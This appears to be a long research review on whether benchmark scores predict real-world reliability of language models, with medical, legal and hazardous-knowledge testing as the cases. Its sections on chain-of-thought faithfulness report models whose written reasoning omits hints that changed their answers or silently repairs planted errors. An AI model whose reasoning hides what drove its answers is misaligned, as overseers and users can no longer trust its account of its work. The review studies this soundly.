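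In *Fragile Thoughts*, only Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini lost 20 to 30% accuracy when units were changed. The large open models lost between 1 and 7 points, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that even the largest models lose 20 to 30%. Part of the loss may come from grading, since many questions do not specify a unit. In one that did, GPT-4o mini was asked how many minutes a job takes and answered 9,600, the correct time in seconds. A person who sees the working can correct the mistake, but a program that reads only the number gets a value 60 times too large.

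The tiny losses from redundant steps are limited evidence of reliability, because the extra remarks were scattered through a complete solution. In the published examples, that solution already included the final answer, so the model only had to copy it. The paper's marks for statistical significance are also hard to interpret, since a loss of 6 points is marked and a loss of 35 is not. Differences of a few points between the large models are best ignored.

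The models responded to wrong calculations in different ways, which the averages do not show. Given 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and gave a wrong answer. Given 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash described it as a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without pointing out the error. A false remark could also cause a wrong answer indirectly. Given a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B did not use the false sum but reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

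### Other people's errors and the model's own

In their replies, the models referred to "the partial solution", as if checking someone else's work. Models can behave quite differently when the same error appears to be their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error).

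A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The 14 models could evidently recognise many of the errors but didn't go back to check.

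Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of its own errors. The share rose to 79.3% with "Wait" added and to 89.4% with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the median number per example was 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning examples.

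### How well reasoning models recover

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested how nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters responded to disturbances in their own chains of thought. The researchers chose 600 mathematics problems with numerical answers, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems in mixed formats, all of which every model had solved. They interrupted each chain at five points with one of seven disturbances, such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model finish eight times. In most conditions, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in a majority of the eight runs. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered worst, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones.

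Recovery can be slow. After the Wikipedia paragraph, reasoning chains grew by 53% to 665%, depending on the model, which matters to a service that limits response length. The models often recovered by expressing doubt ("Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War"). When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content, the models expressed doubt less often, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disturbance. Developers who tidy or shorten a model's reasoning before it continues should check that this doesn't have the same effect.

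Older models were much worse at finding mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 44% and OpenAI's o3 scored 91% on a test of locating the first wrong step in a piece of arithmetic. Results from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models. Researchers have largely not tested how the newest closed models respond to disturbed reasoning steps, because most providers do not let outsiders write into a model's reasoning.

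### Repairs that the reasoning does not show

A model can give the correct final answer after a planted error without correcting the error in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four open models and graded the end of the reasoning separately from the final answer. In 55 to 78% of GSM8K problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 ended their reasoning with a wrong result and then gave the right answer. They corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B corrected the error in writing in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%. Models also reached the right answer without a written correction on new problems that they could not have memorised, and when the researchers hid the question and left only the damaged reasoning.

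Researchers interpret an answer that stays the same despite a planted error in opposite ways. Robustness tests count it as a success. The early faithfulness tests described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) treat it as a warning sign, because an error in the reasoning should change the answer if the answer depends on that reasoning. Whether the model writes down the correction helps to decide between these interpretations. If it notes that 430 mg should be 270 mg, a reader can follow how it reached 11 ml. If it goes from 430 mg to 11 ml without comment, the written steps do not explain the answer.

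*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers chlamydia in the MedQA case, then switches to syphilis when the prompt adds that a professor favours syphilis. If its reasoning discusses only the symptoms, it is unfaithful because it omits the hint that changed the answer.

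In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice items from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Some newer models therefore acknowledge hints much more often, but the exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a patient who sees only the answer would usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

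The multiple-choice format adds some noise to this test. On a four-option question, a model that switches at random to one of the other three options will choose the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions to make such coincidences less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an unmentioned hint proves only that the reasoning is incomplete. They took chains that had failed the hint test in three small models and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected answers even though it left out the hint. When they sampled 16 chains per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. It rarely mentioned hints hidden in formatting, however many chains they sampled.

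Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a whole chain of reasoning over one omission. It is less useful to a doctor, who normally reads a single chain and would want to know if a colleague's note had changed the diagnosis. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model's reasoning may therefore explain a long dose calculation better than a diagnosis the model recognises at once.

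### When people or programs use the steps

Many developers already treat the reasoning as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning in this way for their methods or safety claims. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

A second model can check the steps, but it tends to miss flaws when the final answer is correct. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gave models mathematics solutions with a valid answer and a planted flaw in the reasoning or the problem. OpenAI's o1 recognised 25.2% of these solutions as flawed, GPT-5 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. People recognised 74.5%, though on an easier selection of problems. Models did worst when a necessary step was missing. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and excused the flaw.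 GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium".

Giving the checker the answer key does not solve this. When Yeadon and colleagues did so with eight models, the share of faulty solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points where the final answer was wrong, but changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3) where it was right. A checker meant to examine reasoning should therefore work without the key, and testers should report its results on right and wrong answers separately.

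A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for checking. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning chains and 4.87 for correct ones. The models' internal activity separated the two far better, but chatbot users have no access to it.

Information from software can also influence an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, then asked for a free-form opinion. When the answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention adapting the answer if the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Old notes retrieved by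 a medical AI assistant may likewise influence its answers without being mentioned in its reasoning.

When a service passes values between programs, the fault test is most useful at each handover. The tester can change the stored dose from 270 mg to 430 mg, or from milligrams to micrograms, and see whether the next step rejects it, corrects the record, or uses the right dose without correcting the record. In the last case, the patient gets the right volume of syrup but the wrong dose stays on file. Checking such a number with an ordinary calculation in code is safer than having a model read it again.

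### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted errors are often easy to spot. Any competent reader would reject 40 − 7 = 89, but the false claim that two values near 11.8 are equal takes work to refute. Testers also tend to plant errors in problems that the model can solve, while its own mistakes occur on problems that exceed its knowledge or skill.

Good recovery from planted errors is no evidence that a model will catch its own. Phan and colleagues found that without planted errors, the same four models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all problems. Of the problems on which their reasoning ended in a wrong result, they recovered on 0 to 11%, whereas the DeepSeek-R1 models recovered from well over half of planted errors. Tsui tested models without reasoning training by showing them their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them. Those models caught only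 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors.

Models could notice the tampering and behave differently because of it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four open reasoning models, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and competition mathematics with numerical answers. Without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance, and when warned they did only modestly better. This makes it less likely that the recoveries happened because models suspected a test, at least for open models.

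A better test for a medical service would use the model's own mistakes. Clinicians could read a sample of its reasoning, including cases with the right final answer, mark the false statements, and pass those statements to the next program or person in the chain. They would probably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

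## Testing with the people who will use the system

A patient who asks a chatbot for help decides what to tell it, reads the reply and chooses what to do. Each of these steps can go wrong even if the model can give the correct answer, and tests of typos, option order or written reasoning don't cover them.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the best action for each. In one, a student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the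 conditions that could explain each scenario.

Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. They had to choose which service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

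When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it named one at most about 48% of the time. None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing what action to take. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people tended to choose less care than they needed.

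With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from the chatbots. But it makes a large benefit very unlikely, including one that would raise GPT-4o's users to the 64.7% the model achieved alone.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model's reply and how much after it.

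| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

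Scores fell by about 26 points on average when participants, rather than researchers, described the case, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. The scoring method may account for part of this. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists five possibilities has more chances of a match than a person who lists one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

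Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what participants left out. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users added symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions, and the other nine never did. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

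Benchmarks such as MedQA present a case that someone has already put into clinical form, while patients start from a vague or misdirected worry. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model made a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation with a person in the UK, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

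Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than the roughly 34% they would have got by picking at random from the models' suggestions. Two participants explained their choice as if the chatbot were a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

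### Two messages about a brain haemorrhage

The student with the headache has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants with this scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One received the reply that this might be a migraine or tension headache, with a suggestion to rest in a dark room, while the other was told to go to an emergency department. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said of the two conversations, as quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times.

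As Bean and colleagues point out, only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a main sign of a bleed. The two messages therefore don't test the effect of wording alone, as paraphrases that keep every fact would. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began. Even without that detail, the first reply was unsafe, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

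Chance may have contributed as well, since each participant got a single reply, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

### Whether MedQA predicted the results

The Oxford researchers then checked whether exam scores would have predicted the poor results with users. They selected the 236 MedQA questions that mention a condition relevant to one of the ten scenarios and tested the three models on them using the standard format, with five solved examples in the prompt.

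The models' MedQA accuracy was higher than users' success at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their success at choosing an action in 26. The models mostly passed the exam standard of about 60%, but in several combinations the MedQA score was above 80% while the user result was below 20%. MedQA scores and user results were also largely uncorrelated, so a high score on gallstone questions, for example, did not indicate that the chatbot would help people with a gallstones case.

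Noise partly explains the missing correlation. Tinnitus had only six items and subarachnoid haemorrhage ten, so one answer changes those scores by 17 and 10 points. The comparison is also mainly between illnesses. A buyer would most like to know whether patients would do better with a model that scores 95% on MedQA than with one that scores 85%, but three models are too few to show this. Small item counts can't explain, however, why user results were lower in 56 of 60 comparisons. A MedQA score is a poor estimate of how often patients will get the right answer, even if it turns out to be useful for ranking models.

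### Replacing the patient with a model

User trials are slow, so some researchers have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and tested model. They prompted it to use lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms.

The simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases and identifying a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

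The simulated patients' results predicted those of real participants weakly or not at all. For the choice of action, real participants scored 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, and for two of the three models the margin of error included zero. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

A simulated patient of this kind has read the whole scenario and can summarise it well, while people in the trial often didn't know which details to include. A simulator that imitates real omissions and misunderstandings might better predict how people fare with a chatbot, and the Oxford team has published its conversations, which developers could use to build and check one. Until a simulator passes such a check, its results can reveal faults in a chatbot but can't establish that people will use it safely.

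### How far the Oxford result carries

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, as GPT-5-mini's MedQA score in the ReMedQA study shows. The Oxford researchers say that newer models may do better on exams, but that nobody knows whether this improvement would help users.

The models could already name a relevant condition almost every time, so more medical knowledge would add little there. They chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so a better model could improve considerably on that task. A newer model might also ask for missing details or give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, which would address the steps where most of the right answers were lost. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what patients would achieve with a model released in late 2026. It is still strong evidence that a model can get near-perfect results alone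 while its users get poor ones.

Participants earned £2.25 and had no symptoms. A real patient can check whether moving his neck hurts, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But he may also be frightened or in too much pain to type, so it is hard to say whether he would do better or worse. The small number of scenarios is a clearer weakness, because 2,400 answers about ten illnesses provide little evidence about rare diseases or unusual symptoms.

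Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial's data support this for three older models, used as plain chatbots by people without a doctor's help. The data don't show whether it is true of later models or of systems built around a clinical task.

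Tests of newer systems on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, have mostly not involved real users. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, the tool recommended too little care for 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the tool to choose between A, B, C and D and prevented clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both exam-style prompts and patient-style messages. The patient-style messages address their objection to the format, but researchers wrote them, so omissions like those in the Oxford study could not occur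 naturally.

### Trials with real patients

The largest favourable trial took place in two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their carers to one of three groups before they saw a specialist. One group used a chatbot called PreA on their own, another used it with help from staff, and the third did not use it. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and tests.

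Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. On five-point scales, patients rated ease of communication at 3.99, compared with 3.44 without PreA, and specialists rated how much the report helped them coordinate care at 3.69, compared with 1.73. The results were about the same with and without staff help. Consultations were shorter across age, income and education groups, which matters because 15% of the participants had no more than primary schooling.

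Some of these gains were easy to achieve because specialists in the control group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been more helpful. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied PreA's conclusions, and could not distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used it from those of patients who had not. This suggests that specialists did not copy its conclusions, but it also means that the trial found no evidence of better diagnoses or treatment.

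*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google trial that compared two chatbots built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of Google's health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment received either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one that followed a fixed sequence. The structured version gathered background, explained what to expect, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary.

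After using the structured version, 73.8% of respondents felt prepared, compared with 57.0% for the plain chatbot. Clinicians who did not know the study design judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones. They rated safety about equally, giving good marks throughout to 93.7% of structured and 96.4% of plain conversations. Both versions used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference came from its instructions, and no multiple-choice score for the model could have predicted it.

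Of the 5,960 people whom the researchers randomised in this study, only 1,656 started and 802 had a health conversation that counted. The clinicians judged only completed conversations, so their ratings leave out anyone who gave up because the chatbot was unhelpful. Two weeks later, only 59 responses came from people who had since seen a clinician, and about 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared. The study excluded people with known sexually transmitted infections, so it provides no evidence about the man in the MedQA case. Because both groups had a chatbot, the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

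Google has also tested AMIE, a system that takes a medical history and suggests diagnoses, with patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although AMIE had no access to medical records. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops among 98 patients, the true rate of chats that need to be stopped could still be as high as 3%.

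Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, presents the AMIE study on Google's blog. The title overstates the result, because the study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...*, summarises a study of people's intentions and actual care after they used an AI symptom checker. They became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This outcome is closer to the Oxford study's than consultation length is, but changes after using a tool are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

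These results show that a chatbot can help real patients when it asks the questions, follows a plan and passes the result to a doctor. PreA did this with a small GPT-4 model, so a stronger model was probably not the main reason for its success. In the Oxford trial, people used either a chatbot or their usual sources, without a doctor's help, and then decided how urgently they needed care. None of these studies repeats that comparison with a current model. The Oxford trial is therefore still the most relevant one for a service that advises patients without a doctor, although its models are out of date.

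### When doctors are the users

Doctors know which details matter and can judge a suggestion, so they should lose less than the public does. The Oxford team cites earlier research in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. A later update to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) added a trial of a newer model, GPT-5.4, that did find an improvement.

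In April 2026, 101 US physicians in general fields each wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They could use ordinary references without AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource for the other two. The order varied between physicians. An automatic grader compared each plan with actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful, and gave more weight to errors that could do severe harm. Agreement between the grader and physicians was about as high as agreement among physicians.

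The physicians wrote better plans when they had GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools, but these plans still scored below those of many models working alone. Some physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did not use it, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

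So doctors also fail to pass on good suggestions, as members of the public did in the Oxford study. Unlike the public, the doctors gained something overall, and the newer model, their training and the different task could each explain that difference. The grader was also strict about omissions, and some physicians may have left out follow-up and counselling because they didn't think it belonged in the plan.

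The opposite error is to accept a bad suggestion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines this with 46 physicians who made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The invitation did not tell them that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong in some cases. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. Testers would see little of this reliance in a trial where the model is nearly always right, so they should include enough cases on which it fails.

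### Designing a user trial

Participants should resemble the people who will use the service, including those who are old, write poorly or rarely use chatbots. The Oxford study matched its groups to the UK population, but everyone came from an online research platform and spoke English. Participants in the Google study all used an Android health app and had agreed to take part in research. A hospital can recruit from its own waiting rooms, as Tao and colleagues did. If it would be unsafe to let patients act on the advice, the hospital can begin with written scenarios.

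The comparison group should do what patients would do without the service. For a public chatbot, that means using search engines and official health websites and asking family, as in the Oxford study. If the service would replace a telephone nurse, the comparison group should speak to a nurse. Participants have to be assigned to the groups at random. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Infermedica's public symptom checker, where users chose between a questionnaire and a chat with a language model. Even with so many sessions, a difference between the two could come from differences between the people who chose them.

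A decision, such as "go to the emergency department today", is a better main outcome than satisfaction. In the Google study, patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between chatbots, but ten laypeople rated them all favourably. In the Oxford study, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had been worse at naming the illness.

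Expert ratings have problems too. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts judged the communication in twelve of the Oxford conversations. When a model failed to reply, one expert saw a technical fault and the other saw hostility. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing outcomes, since deaths matter most but have many causes, while outcomes that researchers can attribute to the model tend to matter less. Measuring which care people choose is a reasonable compromise, provided the report counts choices of too little care and too much care separately.

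The number of answers needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For two shares p₁ and p₂, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each group provides about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. If the comparison group chooses the right action 43% of the time, detecting a rise to 53% takes about 390 answers per group, and detecting a rise to 48% takes about 1,550. Several answers from one person count for less than the same number from different people. Drop-out can raise the requirement enormously. At the rate of the Google study, 800 reports of a real appointment would require about 80,000 people at the start.

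More participants can't make up for too few scenarios. If a chatbot's benefit varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average benefit over ten scenarios has a standard error of almost 5 points, however many people take part. With forty scenarios, the standard error is about 2.4 points. A study also needs enough emergency scenarios to assess them separately, because an average over mostly mild complaints can hide a failure to recognise a haemorrhage.

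Preregistration means publishing a study's design and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. Bean and colleagues preregistered the human trial but added the MedQA and simulated-patient comparisons later, so those comparisons are more exploratory. They also had to change the rule for ending data collection after technical faults left 98 participants without a reply from the model. They replaced these participants, which makes sense in a study of model responses. In a trial of a finished service, a patient who gets no reply should stay in the results, because a real patient would still have to decide what to do.

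The plan should name the model version, its instructions and its settings, and state which result would stop the launch. For a patient service, that result could be any sign that the service's users choose too little care in emergencies more often than the comparison group does, even if the users do better on average.

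## Checking scores in law and in AI safety testing

The Oxford trial found that chatbots' medical exam scores poorly predicted what patients achieved with them. People also cite multiple-choice scores as evidence that chatbots can help those without a lawyer, and developers use such scores to judge whether a model is safe to release.

### Legal questions from people without a lawyer

In 2023, researchers announced that GPT-4 could pass the US bar exam. Others disputed their method, but the news coverage suggested to the public that chatbots could answer legal questions, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. Many people have reason to ask chatbots such questions, since at least one side has no lawyer in about three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year.

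That figure comes from *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School. They argue that legal benchmarks leave out a lawyer's hardest work, because someone has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. US judges and court clerks report that people who represent themselves submit filings that are hard to read, leave out important information and bury the facts that matter in a long story. Lou and Shin therefore treat a benchmark score as an upper bound on how well a model will serve such people.

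To illustrate the gap, they took 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They distorted the questions in three ways:

- They put a typo in every fourth, third or second word.
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and as many after it, and removed all line breaks.
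- They inserted two such sentences between every two sentences of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell, although adding more typos did not always lower it. The ranking of the three models changed under each kind of distortion.

The experiment is much weaker than the argument. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of three similar models could easily change by chance. All three are small models from one company, and even the lightest typo setting adds more typos than ordinary typing does. The distortions also leave every fact in the question, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of omitted facts or popular misconceptions about the law, which are probably the larger problem. Lou and Shin present the results as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions from them.

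Answer options can also contain clues that let a model answer without the question, depending on how they are written. LEXam's four-option questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that models shown only these options score at chance. The paper's main test was a Ukrainian exam for judges, whose options are complete legal statements. Its author removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, which left 8,128 of 11,990. Without the questions, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining items, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Filtering a benchmark with one model therefore doesn't remove all the clues that a stronger model can use.

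### Leaving out the facts that decide a case

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured omissions directly. They showed 16 students the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, took the papers away, and asked them to write to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, and the other students included 68.1%, in messages of similar length.

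The researchers then wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 court judgments, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Models had to predict whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. In one condition, the models could first question a simulated client for up to three rounds. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

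| Model | Decisive facts missing | Missing, but the model can ask | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions recovered only 26 to 40% of what these models lost. Questions on the wrong subject made results worse, lowering Claude Opus 5's score to 0.386. In a pilot study, three advanced models told the user in only 4.2 to 7.3% of cases that essential information was missing, and predicted a verdict outright in more than a third.

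These losses are probably larger than the average user would see, because the researchers deliberately removed the facts that decided each case. On the other hand, the simulated client had the case facts to hand and willingly answered every relevant question, which real clients often don't.

Lawyers noticed the same weakness in ordinary chatbot replies. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into three-turn conversations and ran them on 23 models. An automatic classifier flagged 58.4% of the responses as containing advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave such advice more often. Four lawyers each read ten conversations and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. One of their main complaints was that the models didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some suggestions would have made migrants more visible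 to the officials trying to deport them.

The lawyers had read the court's decision first, so they knew what mattered in each case. Forty conversations are also too few to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad advice. Still, all three studies suggest that an exam score overstates how safe a chatbot is for people without lawyers. The score is a better guide for a lawyer who supplies the facts and checks the answer.

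### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it could help someone cause mass harm. A common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could assist misuse. It has 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. A high score is a reason for further tests or stronger safeguards, and developers cite a low or unremarkable score as evidence that a release adds little danger.

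The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes such a comparison. Its model scored 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry, the lowest of the four models tested in both subjects. The others, all open-weight, scored between 83.2% and 86.4% in biology and between 65.9% and 76.5% in chemistry. The margin of error in chemistry is about 4.5 points, so the 1.3-point gap between the model and the next lowest is too small to distinguish them.

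The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also uses the chemistry questions, but warns that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry. It adds agent tests, refusal tests and a trial with human participants, and concludes that the model adds no material biological-weapons capability beyond what a comparable open-weight model offers.

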